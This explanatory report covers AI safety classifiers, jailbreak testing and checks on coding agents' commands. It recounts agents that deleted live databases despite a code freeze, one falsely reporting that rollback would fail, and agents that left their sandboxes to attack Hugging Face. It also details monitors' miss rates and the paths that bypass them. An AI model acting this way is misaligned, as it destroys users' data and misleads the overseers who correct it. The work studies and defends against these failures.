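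Anthropic tested the system on a month of real traffic from December 2025 in a shadow deployment, where classifiers typically score traffic without blocking anything. This after-the-fact monitoring showed how many users the system would refuse before it could refuse any. The probe escalated about 5.5 percent of traffic, and the full system flagged 0.05 percent of queries. In its summary, Anthropic calls these flags refusals of harmless queries, but Cunningham and colleagues count every flagged query, and some of the flags may have been correct.

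| System | Computing cost (first design = 100) | Serious jailbreaks found | Queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

A jailbreak counted as serious if it got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. Cunningham and colleagues call the final system the most robust, but a single success is weak evidence for this. If the system were only as robust as the two-stage cascade, 198,000 attempts would still produce one success or none about half the time. Expert testers outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks in the cascade, but only with much effort and automated tools.

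The size of the improvement in refusals also depends on the baseline. Anthropic reports an 87 percent drop from the 0.38 percent of 2025, but in the table the drop from the first design is about a third, and the cascade refused fewer queries than the final system. The fall in cost is much clearer. Anthropic puts the final system's overhead at roughly 1 percent of the cost of running Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7 percent for the first version, so expense is no longer a strong objection for a company that runs its own model. A company that rents a model normally can't see the model's activations and would have to pay for a separate classifier.

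### Judging an unfinished sentence

The sentence "You can stop taking the tablets" might continue "when your doctor agrees" or "as soon as you feel better". If a classifier stops the response at "tablets", it will interrupt many good answers, but if it waits for the end of the sentence, it will already have let the harmful advice through.

The same difficulty affects training. Suppose two answers share a harmless opening, and only one goes on to describe how to make a poison. Ordinary training applies each answer's label to all of its tokens, so the opening is marked harmful once and harmless once, and the probe learns to score it at about 50 percent. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by giving each token a weight proportional to exp(z̄ₜ/τ), where z̄ₜ is the probe's raw score averaged over 16 tokens and τ is a constant. Tokens that look harmless then get almost no weight, so the probe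 can score the opening low with almost no penalty. A high-scoring token in a harmless answer gets a large weight, so training penalizes it heavily. The averaging keeps a single odd token from stopping an answer.

*Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from the team behind the Qwen models, describes a different way to find the point where an answer turns harmful. The researchers cut the answer off after each token and have several language models continue it. They mark a token as the start of the harm if at least 85 percent of the continuations are unsafe or controversial and another model judges the text so far to be already unsafe. The second condition is needed because some models will turn even an innocent opening into something harmful.

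Qwen3Guard comes in one version that reads complete responses and another that scores each token as it arrives. Comparing them shows how much accuracy a classifier loses by not seeing the whole response. On English responses, the largest model had an F1 score of 83.9 with the full text and 81.1 when streaming. F1 combines the share of flags that are right with the share of harmful texts found, on a scale up to 100. A loss of two or three points seems acceptable if it makes it possible to intervene while the response is being written.

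The streaming version does not always flag unsafe content promptly. In about 86 percent of 813 test responses, its first flag fell in the sentence that human annotators had marked. On 569 responses that included the model's reasoning before its answer, it caught the unsafe content within 128 tokens (roughly a hundred words, enough for several steps of a recipe) in only about 67 percent. The researchers attribute the difference to models' informal, unstructured reasoning.

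A streaming classifier also has many chances to flag a harmless response by mistake. *NExT-Guard* (2026), which compares several streaming systems, counts a response as unsafe if the classifier triggers at any point in it. If each token had an independent one-in-a-million chance of a false flag, a harmless answer of 1,000 tokens would have a 0.1 percent chance of being cut off. Errors on neighbouring tokens tend to occur together, so the risk doesn't rise in direct proportion to length, but long answers still carry more risk than short ones. Qwen3Guard requires two flagged tokens in a row before it acts.

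### Holding text back or retracting it

Flagging a harmful sentence quickly is of limited use if the sentence is already on the user's screen. The operator can hold each piece of text in a buffer until the classifier clears it, or show the text immediately and stop or retract the answer if the classifier later flags it.

Amazon's cloud service offers both synchronous and asynchronous filtering. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* explains that the default, synchronous mode holds back one or more chunks of the response until the scan finishes, which adds some delay but improves accuracy. Microsoft's asynchronous filter shows text at once. According to Microsoft's *Content streaming*, the filter is guaranteed to flag offending text within about 1,000 characters, the length of a long paragraph, and the stream then stops. Microsoft warned customers that the faster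 mode weakens real-time checking of small sections of output.

A buffer doesn't have to be very noticeable. If a model writes 50 tokens a second, a 40-token buffer delays the start of the answer by 0.8 seconds, and the rest then appears at normal speed. The Qwen researchers used a 40-token buffer in a system that, after a flag, deletes the unsafe passage and has the model try again, up to five times. With a small Qwen model, the share of responses that one judge rated safe rose from 47.5 to 85.7 percent. The average delay was 70 tokens, or 1.4 seconds at 50 tokens a second. The test prompts appear to have been mostly harmful, so ordinary users would probably wait less.

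The operator of a classifier may not control the software needed to retract a response. When Anthropic's classifiers halt a response to an outside developer's program, the developer receives the partial text and a refusal code. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* tells developers to write their own message to the user and to remove the refused turn from the conversation, or the refusals will continue. A careful developer will also clear the partial answer from the screen, but the user may already have copied it.

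How much this matters depends on the harm. A synthesis procedure that stops at the second of twelve steps is of little use, but one line is enough to reveal a password or a private address. To prevent that, the operator needs a buffer at least as long as the harmful phrase plus the classifier's delay. The buffer also has to work as designed. During Anthropic's 2025 tests, a programming error let participants receive up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged the answer, and one report looked like a universal jailbreak until the researchers found the error.

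### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose a service handles 1 million exchanges a day, of which 100 are harmful. Its classifier catches 90 percent of these and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the harmless ones. It will flag 90 harmful exchanges and about 1,000 harmless ones, so only 8 percent of its flags are right. In general,

share of flags that are right = h·c / (h·c + (1 − h)·f)

where h is the share of exchanges that are harmful, c the share of those that the classifier catches, and f the false positive rate. Benchmarks hide the effect of a small h because they usually contain far more harmful text than real traffic does.

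Suppose a second classifier examines only the flagged exchanges and keeps 95 percent of the true flags and 5 percent of the false ones. About 86 true and 50 false flags remain, so 63 percent of the remaining flags are correct. The share of harmful exchanges caught falls only slightly, from 90 percent to 85.5 percent.

This result assumes that the two classifiers make independent errors, but a harmless question about pesticides may well mislead both. If the second classifier upheld half of the false flags, 500 would remain and only 15 percent of all flags would be right. It therefore helps that Anthropic's probe and classifier make different mistakes, although their errors are not fully independent either. In the imagined service, Anthropic's refusal rate of 0.05 percent would mean 500 refusals a day. Even if all 100 harmful exchanges were among them, four out of five refusals would be mistakes.

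Whether such a rate is acceptable depends on what happens after a flag. If an analyst spent five minutes on each of the 1,090 flags from the single classifier, triage would take about 90 hours a day, which could make the classifier unusable as a source of alerts. It could still be tolerable as an inline filter, because the flags need no triage and a wrongly refused user can rephrase the question or go elsewhere.

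Google allowed for rare attacks when it built probes for its Gemini models. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe probes that look for requests for help with cyberattacks. They examine only the prompt, so they can stop an answer before it begins but can't halt one partway. In choosing the threshold, the researchers weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. They compared the probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model that they instructed to classify the same prompts. The error rates, in percent, were:

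| | Chosen probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding requests wrongly flagged | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Legitimate security questions wrongly flagged | 6.7 | 14.1 |
| Attacks in one short prompt missed | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| Attacks that develop over several turns missed | 26.3 | 13.5 |
| Attacks reworded to avoid detection missed | 42.5 | 20.7 |

The probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as Flash. It did about as well on simple attacks but much worse on difficult ones. On its own, it would also flag about 7,000 of every million ordinary coding requests. Kramár and colleagues combine the two, using the probe's result when its score is very high or very low and sending the cases in between to Flash. This combination made fewer weighted errors than Flash alone at about one fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error overlap.

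The probe in Anthropic's cascade can't refuse anything without a second check, while Google's can act without one when its score is very high. Google's design saves some computing, but if the probe wrongly gives a very high score, the mistake goes uncorrected.

### Who receives the wrongful refusals

An average refusal rate understates how often people are refused when their work resembles the forbidden subject. A rate of 0.05 percent is negligible for most users, but a toxicologist may be refused every day. Google's probe wrongly flagged legitimate security questions about ten times as often as ordinary coding requests. Sharma and colleagues found that refusals rose more on chemistry questions than on general traffic, and Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

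Anthropic acknowledges that it needs to reduce false positives from the classifiers on Claude Fable 5, a model from 2026. According to the vendor WaveSpeed, Anthropic says these classifiers trigger in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. This figure can't be compared directly with 0.05 percent of queries, because a session can contain dozens of queries and these classifiers also cover cybersecurity and AI engineering. Users can also trigger a check without typing anything suspicious. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that the classifiers on its Opus 5 models examine everything the model reads, including files and search results.

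One remedy is to make a flag less disruptive to the user. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes sending flagged requests to Opus 5, which has less knowledge of biology and would be less help to an attacker. A student with an innocent question still gets a decent answer. The remedy works less well for a specialist who needs the stronger model, and it can confuse anyone measuring the model's performance. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Anthropic's programming tool recorded a switch to another model in a separate log entry and not in the answer, so independent evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model had produced it.

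Anthropic also considers how trustworthy an account appears when it decides what to block. This could keep it from blocking the toxicologist, if it can tell a real laboratory from someone pretending to be one.

### Harm outside the classifier's view

Anthropic's published tests cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and Google's cover cyberattacks. Both companies chose subjects where a single detailed answer might contribute to a disaster. Developers can extend the method to other subjects by rewriting the constitution, but each subject adds false alarms. If each of ten subjects caused false alarms in 0.05 percent of exchanges, a service with a million exchanges a day could wrongly refuse 5,000 of them.

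Qwen3Guard covers much more, from violence and self-harm to copyright. People disagree more about what counts as harmful in these areas than they do about weapons, since few think a chatbot should explain how to produce nerve gas. Qwen3Guard can label a text "controversial", and the operator decides whether to treat that as unsafe. On one collection of test prompts, the mid-sized version that reads complete texts scored 90.8 when controversial prompts counted as unsafe and 76.3 when they counted as safe. On another, the corresponding scores were 68.3 and 80.7. No single threshold could suit both collections, because the people who labelled them had different standards.

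None of these systems is meant to catch ordinary mistakes. If a chatbot gives the wrong dose of a common medicine, the answer will look like any other medical answer, and a classifier could not flag the error without information about the right dose.

Harm can also be spread over several exchanges that each look innocent. An exchange classifier can take earlier turns in the same conversation into account, but this remains difficult. Google trained its probe on conversations that gradually become malicious, and the probe still missed about three times as many of those attacks as it did attacks in a single short prompt.

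A check that blocks only some answers can still prevent a long project from succeeding. Sharma and colleagues assume a 60 percent chance of a detailed answer at each step, based on their most successful attacker. If a project needs detailed answers at ten independent steps, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6 percent. This understates the attacker's chances, because an attacker can ask again and may find some steps in a library. The calculation also shows why Anthropic worries most about universal jailbreaks, which would make success at one step a good predictor of success at the next.

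A classifier that checks one conversation at a time cannot connect it with another from last week or from a different account. Making that connection requires stored records of both conversations. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* notes that Anthropic requires users of Fable 5 to let the company keep such records, including their prompts and outputs, for 30 days.

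## Deleted databases and checks before an agent's command runs

A streaming classifier has some time to stop a harmful answer because the model writes it a word at a time. There is no such time with an agent's command, because switching off the agent won't stop a database deletion that the server has already accepted. Coding agents, which write and run software for developers, may issue hundreds of commands in a long task. Two such agents deleted live company databases, one in July 2025 and one in April 2026.

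### What the agents deleted

Replit sells a coding agent that builds applications from plain-English instructions. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-industry forum SaaStr, was nine days into a trial of it when the agent deleted his live database. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software, and had warned the agent about it several times. The Greek Courier (2025) reports that the database held records of 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies.

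The agent then falsely told Lemkin that a rollback to an earlier saved state would not work. Lemkin wrote in a post on 18 July 2025, reproduced by LatestLY, that the rollback did work, though Fortune (2025) describes the recovery as manual. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have given up on data that still existed. According to Tom's Hardware, the agent also explained that it had "panicked instead of thinking". A language model generates such explanations the same way it generates any other text, so they are weak evidence of what went wrong, and an investigator needs the log of commands.

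The second case involves PocketOS, which makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* dates the deletion of the company's database and backups to 24 April 2026. PocketOS was using Cursor, a coding tool, with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 for a routine task in a staging environment (a copy of a system used for testing). The agent ran into a credential mismatch. According to VPNCentral's *Claude-powered Cursor agent deleted PocketOS production database in 9 seconds*, it then found an access key for Railway, the company's hosting provider, in an unrelated file.

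Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, had stored that key for managing web domains and didn't know that it could also delete storage volumes. The agent used it to send Railway a single request to delete the volume that held the live database, and Railway's system asked for no confirmation. Crane says in his account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, that the deletion took nine seconds and included all the volume's backups. Railway kept those backups inside the volume. The newest backup that PocketOS could still recover was three months old, according to *9 Seconds to Wipe Production* (2026), gu-log's summary of Crane's post.

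The founder noticed the loss quickly and publicly appealed to Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. The outage still lasted 30 hours, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* reports that Railway at first indicated it could not recover the data, but later restored it.

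The command that gu-log prints shows that Railway's log would have contained a standard delete request with a valid key. A monitor that flagged this request on arrival would have given an analyst nine seconds to react, and the request might already have been impossible to cancel. The better warning sign came earlier, when an agent with a staging task read a key from an unrelated file. To act on that sign, a monitor would have had to record file reads and block the agent's next step without waiting for a person.

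### Permissions and separate environments

The simplest protection is to give the agent no access to the live database. Lemkin's code freeze was only text in the model's context, so the model could follow it on most runs and still violate it on one. If the agent's database account lacks permission to delete, the database rejects every delete command the agent sends.

Two days after Lemkin's post, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced automatic separation of development and production databases. According to Fortune, Replit also improved its rollback system and developed a "planning-only" mode that lets users discuss changes with the agent without risking the live application.

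The PocketOS incident shows why separate environments are not enough. The agent was working in staging, but a key it could reach also worked on production. Each key therefore has to be limited to one environment and to the operations it was made for. Before giving an agent access to a folder, a company should find every key stored there and check what each one can do. Crane's key looked harmless because of what he had created it for, but Railway's system gave it much wider powers.

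Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxes, which confine an agent to certain files and connections, as safe but laborious to maintain, because each new capability needs configuring and any task that requires network access breaks the isolation. In another article, Anthropic says that it has put most of its engineering effort into this kind of containment, and that many of its most surprising security failures happened there.

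Permissions also allow both good and bad uses of the same access. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) gives the example of an agent that leaks a customer database over a web connection it is allowed to use, without leaving its sandbox. An agent whose job is to restructure a live database needs permission to alter it. For such tasks, a person or a program has to judge each command.

### Why people approve dangerous commands

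Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked the user for approval before it ran a command or modified a file. Anthropic first reported that users approved 93 percent of these prompts and later reported 97 percent. Most commands are harmless and deserve approval, so these rates alone don't prove that users are careless. How well the prompts work as a check depends on how often users reject dangerous commands.

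Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew only that it was a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 percent) rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17 percent early in the session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, a decline called approval fatigue.

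Anthropic's automated reviewer, described below, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 percent, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers stopped only six that it had allowed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the total to just 943.

The gap may be a different size in ordinary work. The testers had no code or customers of their own at stake, and a developer guarding a live database may read more carefully. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result. Low stakes are less likely to explain the decline within each session, because the stakes stayed the same throughout.

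Frequent prompts also lead people to switch off the protection. By June 2026, about 48 percent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had set rules that let it run any shell command, or had done practically the same by allowing any Python or JavaScript program. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts bypassed. People take larger decisions more seriously. Users rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude Code presented for whole tasks, compared with 3 percent of its requests for individual actions. Human review is probably more useful for a few consequential choices than for every command.

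### Auto mode: a second model reviews the command

Auto mode hands most of these approvals to a second model, which checks an action before it takes effect. Tools that can only read or search are on a fixed list and skip this review. Edits to files inside the project also skip it, because developers can inspect and reverse them through version control. The second model reviews nearly everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project. Auto mode also suspends any user rule broad enough to let arbitrary programs skip the review.

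In the original design, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, the reviewer saw only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The software removed the agent's remarks so that a persuasive but mistaken claim, such as "this is safe because the user approved it earlier", could not influence the decision. It also removed tool results, because a web page or file might contain injected instructions.

When Anthropic tested other combinations, including the agent's remarks and the tool results made the reviewer worse at recognising actions that went too far. A reviewer shown only the tool calls missed the fewest of these actions, but it also blocked actions the user had plainly requested. Under the chosen design, if the agent asks to cancel job "abc123", the reviewer can't tell whether the agent found that ID in a list or invented it.

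The reviewer's instructions are to treat everything the agent chooses for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. A request to "clean up old branches" does not authorise deleting branches from a shared server, because the user may have meant only local copies. The default policy has more than twenty rules about what to block, including mass deletion, disabling logging and searching for credentials. In one incident behind these rules, an agent hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other keys. The PocketOS agent did something very similar, but it ran in Cursor, so the case did not test auto mode.

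The review has two stages. In the first, the model answers with a single token, yes or no, under an instruction to err on the side of blocking. If it wants to block, a second stage examines the same material again and reasons step by step before deciding. Nearly all the input is identical, so the system can reuse the computation from the first stage. Anthropic measured these error rates:

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real tool calls) | Real overeager actions missed (52) | Artificial data leaks missed (1,000) |
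|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage cuts wrongful blocks from about 850 to about 40 in 10,000 calls, but it also lets through roughly one in nine of the overeager actions that the first stage caught. A company could run the first stage alone where a mistake would do serious damage, but a 200-call task would then have about 17 calls wrongly blocked.

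The 17 percent miss rate is the figure most relevant to deleted databases, but it is imprecise because it comes from about nine misses among 52 actions. The underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 percent. The 52 examples also came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the test excludes dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as authorised by the user. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes). The agent then tries a force-push, which would overwrite the shared history of the code, and the reviewer treats the vague request as permission. Anthropic tried changing the reviewer's instructions to correct this but found no changes whose benefits outweighed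 their drawbacks.

When the system blocks a command, it tells the agent why and instructs it to continue the task in a safer way, without trying to get around the decision. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the system asks the user, or ends the process if no user is present. A wrongly blocked agent therefore usually has to make just one more attempt.

Later versions give the reviewer more information. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, it receives information about which files have changed. It also checks whether code is about to go to a public or private destination. Anthropic added context of this kind after Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the reviewer with artificial attacks. The miss rate on those attacks fell from 12 to 7 percent. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro,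 Max and Team plans. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

Evidence from ordinary use is less clear than evidence from the controlled experiment. In May and June 2026, Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 percent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. But users had chosen their own mode, another model graded the harm, and the sample contained only flagged sessions, so the comparison can't establish how much of the difference auto mode caused.

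### Codex: review at the edge of a sandbox

OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes how Codex, the company's coding agent, works in a sandbox with fixed limits on its file and network access. When Codex needs to cross those limits, it submits a request, which a separate agent reviews in place of a person. Using this reviewer doesn't change the limits. If PocketOS had used a sandbox with no network access, the request to Railway would have needed approval, however ordinary it looked.

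Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, present the system as a safer default for coding agents. OpenAI says that with it, Codex stops for human approval about 200 times less often than in manual mode, and that the reviewer approves around 99 percent of the requests it receives. Claude Code's users had a lower approval rate, but approval rates again reveal little about the quality of review, because a good reviewer and an inattentive one can both approve nearly everything when nearly everything is safe.

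A test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs gives some idea of how much the reviewer helps. Trajectory Labs tried 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 19.03 percent of attempts when Codex had full access and 5.83 percent with Auto-review, a reduction of about 70 percent. No attacks succeeded against the three Claude models in auto mode. But attacks on the latest Claude models succeeded only 0.09 percent of the time on average without auto mode, so the test provides very little evidence about how well Anthropic's reviewer works. Anthropic acknowledges that OpenAI has since released a new version of Auto-review, which could change the results.

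OpenAI also tested Auto-review on recordings of runs from July 2026, when its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. In preliminary results, the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. But a recording shows only what an agent did when nothing stopped it. After a block, the agent might have tried a different route that the reviewer would have missed. Or one early block might have prevented everything that followed, because later steps depend on earlier ones. Only a live trial can show which would happen more often.

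### Rules about what happened earlier

A command can be safe or dangerous depending on what came before it. Deleting a volume is routine after the owner has approved it and someone has tested a backup. Runtime verification checks a running system's events against formal rules that can take earlier events into account.

Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, wrote such rules in a temporal logic, a mathematical language for statements about time. One of them is

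always, for every a: destructive(a) → once approved(a)

"Once" means "at some earlier moment", so the rule permits a destructive action on `a` only if an approval came first. Four similar rules cover disabling a protection, moving money, sending data out, and changing a device or its settings. The language can also express time limits, such as requiring consent within the past 24 hours.

The researchers applied the five rules to recorded runs from existing benchmarks. The rules flagged 71.8 percent of 483 attack chains from the STAC collection and 70.1 percent of 1,931 successful attacks on AgentDojo. They also flagged 29.3 percent of 123 harmless AgentDojo runs. In the banking tasks, they flagged 97.4 percent of the successful attacks but also 79.2 percent of the harmless runs.

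The precision is poor because AgentDojo's records contain no approvals. The condition therefore never holds, and the rule flags every risky action, just as a plain list of forbidden verbs would. To use these rules well, a company first needs to record approvals in a form that software can check, along with the time and the exact object that the person approved.

The rules flagged something before the final harmful call in 52.4 percent of the successful AgentDojo attacks, with a median lead of one tool call. In another 17.7 percent, the first flag came at the harmful call itself. In both cases the flag can be early enough for an inline check, but a person would not have time to read an alert.

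Yang's AgentTrust applies 170 rules to each proposed action and checks each session for seven dangerous sequences of actions, such as reading a file of passwords, encoding it and sending it to a website. It returned the expected verdict in 95 percent of 300 test scenarios, typically within a few milliseconds. Yang built both the rules and the scenarios, so accuracy on another company's commands could well be lower. If AgentTrust breaks down while checking an action, it flags the action for review instead of letting it through.

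### Predicting an unsafe state

The rules above describe sequences that people already know are dangerous. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates how likely an agent is to reach an unsafe state from its current one. An expert first chooses a few yes-or-no questions, such as whether the stove is on, whether a household robot is in the kitchen, and whether the robot has been away too long. Each combination of answers is one abstract state.

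ProbGuard then counts how often the agent moved between these states in earlier runs. It estimates the probability of moving from state i to state j as

P(j | i) = (nᵢⱼ + 1) / (nᵢ + kᵢ)

where nᵢⱼ is the number of observed moves from i to j, nᵢ is the number of all moves out of i, and kᵢ is the number of moves that are possible from i. Adding 1 to each count keeps a possible move from having zero probability merely because nobody has seen it yet. In the stove example, the estimated chance that the robot turns the stove on next is 31 in 184, or about 17 percent.

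The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the next step depends only on the current state. Software can use it to calculate the probability that the agent never reaches an unsafe state. If that probability falls below a chosen threshold, ProbGuard either stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt. With a threshold of 0.9, for instance, a probability of 0.86 would trigger an intervention.

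Wang and colleagues tested this on a simulated household agent running on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model:

| Intervention | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop the agent below 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop the agent below 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn the agent below 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Stopping the agent at the strict threshold prevented unsafe runs mainly by keeping it from completing tasks. For every 100 unsafe runs avoided, the agent completed about 129 fewer tasks, compared with about 44 fewer when ProbGuard issued a warning instead. However, a warning works only if the agent changes course, so it is a weak safeguard before an irreversible command.

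In a driving simulator, whose control software is not a language model, earlier warnings came with more false alarms. At a threshold of 0.7, warnings came as much as 38.66 seconds before a violation, but every safe scenario was also flagged. At 0.3 there were no false alarms, but warnings came between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds ahead, and the shortest would be too late to be useful.

Applying the method to databases would require states such as "production key available", "backup tested" and "delete request prepared", as well as many past runs. Wang and colleagues used only 30 runs per scenario, but calculated that a formal guarantee for driving would require between 185 and 1,016. Deletions like the one at PocketOS are rare, and an agent's first use of a forgotten key may not fit any of the states the expert chose.

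### What a check adds to a long task

ProbGuard can calculate the probabilities for each state in advance and then look them up. A lookup takes 5 to 8 milliseconds for the smallest household models and less than 50 for one with 32 states, compared with an average of 430 for a fresh calculation. In the driving tests, each check took about 100 milliseconds.

A language model can also run checks this quickly. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Uber that uses one to check messages to and from customer-facing agents. The median check took 19 to 25 milliseconds, and nine in ten finished within 57 to 61 milliseconds. At the heaviest load tested, one in a hundred took longer than 104 milliseconds. The model answers with one token, and about 93 percent of its input is the same every time, so the server can reuse most of the computation. These times exclude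 network delay, and earlier tests with models on outside servers could not consistently stay below 100 milliseconds. The system checks only users' requests and final answers, so it would miss a delete command in the middle of a task.

If each check takes 100 milliseconds, 200 checks add 20 seconds to a task, which hardly matters when the agent works for an hour. A person who took five seconds over each of the 200 commands would add almost 17 minutes and would have to stay at the computer throughout. Reviewers that write out their reasoning take longer, but auto mode uses one only for the few actions that its first stage flags.

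Wrongful blocks accumulate faster. If the reviewer wrongly blocks 0.4 percent of harmless calls, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrongful block in 200 calls is

1 − (1 − 0.004)²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.55

Because the agent can try another way after a block, a 55 percent chance of interruption adds less than one extra attempt on average. It would be a serious defect if each block ended the task. As with wrongful refusals by classifiers, the blocks will affect some people, such as developers who maintain deletion tools, more than others.

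The payroll company Gusto found at least one block in about 10 percent of its sessions, which Anthropic offers as evidence that auto mode is effective without slowing legitimate tasks. But with an error rate of 0.4 percent, a session of only 26 checked calls would have a 10 percent chance of a wrongful block. Gusto's figure could therefore arise even if the reviewer had stopped nothing dangerous. Someone would have to examine the blocked commands to find out whether any were dangerous.

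### Actions that never reach the check

These error rates apply only to actions that the reviewer receives. To find out which actions those are, Toyoda and colleagues listed 15 paths by which an agent's decision can take effect and eight arrangements of controls. They worked out which paths each arrangement should cover based on its design, then ran 15 test actions while a sensor in the operating system's kernel recorded what happened.

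A gateway in front of an agent's web-based tools checks only one of the 15 paths unconditionally. A check inside the harness, the software that connects the model to its tools, covers five. A control in the kernel could cover 13. Every arrangement outside the kernel, including a gateway combined with a harness check, misses five paths, among them scheduled jobs and background processes that continue after the original command has finished.

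In the PocketOS case, the agent deleted the volume with a command-line program that sent a web request straight to Railway. The request would have bypassed a gateway that inspects only calls to registered tools, but a harness check on shell commands could have examined the command before it ran. If the agent had put the same request into a scheduled job, the harness could have checked the command that created the job but not the later deletion.

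The experiments covered only four of the 15 paths, so much of the analysis is still untested. They also showed that a real product can cover less than its position in the system allows. ActPlane, a kernel-level control, checked seven of the 15 test actions and missed the other eight, including all seven tool calls. The evaluation didn't measure whether a control makes good decisions about the actions it checks.

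The share of dangerous actions a reviewer stops is its coverage multiplied by its accuracy. A reviewer that receives 60 percent of an agent's dangerous actions and catches 83 percent of those stops about half of all dangerous actions. Perfect accuracy would raise that to 60 percent. A company in this position would gain more by closing an unchecked path, for instance by blocking direct network connections.

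### Making deletion reversible

If a company can undo a deletion, the check beforehand doesn't have to be perfect, and after-the-fact monitoring becomes useful again. After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended a policy that delays deletions by 48 hours. Under such a policy the data disappears from use, but the provider can still restore it during the delay. The company will recover everything if

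detection delay + response delay < time before permanent deletion

Crane's ten minutes would have easily met this condition, as would a nightly log analysis if an analyst responded the next morning. However, the delay helps only if the agent cannot use its key to shorten the delay or empty the store of deleted data.

Backups protect against a wider range of mistakes, including gradual corruption that nobody notices for a week. A company that restores a backup loses the changes made since the last usable copy, which for PocketOS initially meant three months of data. Hourly copies would reduce the loss to an hour or less, if the agent can't delete them too. They should be in a separate account, under a key that no agent can read. Somebody also has to practise restoring them, because an agent's report about recovery can be wrong, as it was in the Replit case.

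Restoring deleted data doesn't undo the other effects of the deletion. Car rental firms still went hours without PocketOS, even though Railway later restored the data. A backup also can't reverse the leak of a document or a payment to a thief. Keeping deleted data takes storage, and can conflict with a customer's request to erase it permanently.

Developers can still decide which actions need a check by whether each one can be undone. Auto mode already applies this principle by letting the agent edit project files without review. PocketOS could have let its agent change the staging system freely while Railway required a person to confirm any volume deletion. That prompt might appear once a month, too rarely for anyone to start approving it out of habit.

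## The July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion: alerts that did not stop the agents

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents spent about two and a half days inside Hugging Face's systems, whereas the deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds. OpenAI's monitoring had raised an alert about such agents two weeks before the break-in, but staff investigated it and let the agents continue.

Hugging Face, the victim, is a platform where people share AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether an agent can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. The agent proves it succeeded by retrieving a hidden piece of text called a flag. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox without internet access. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, an internal research model trained to be very persistent accounted for most of the activity, and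 GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for a smaller part.

OpenAI let three outside researchers study the agents' behaviour. Two came from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

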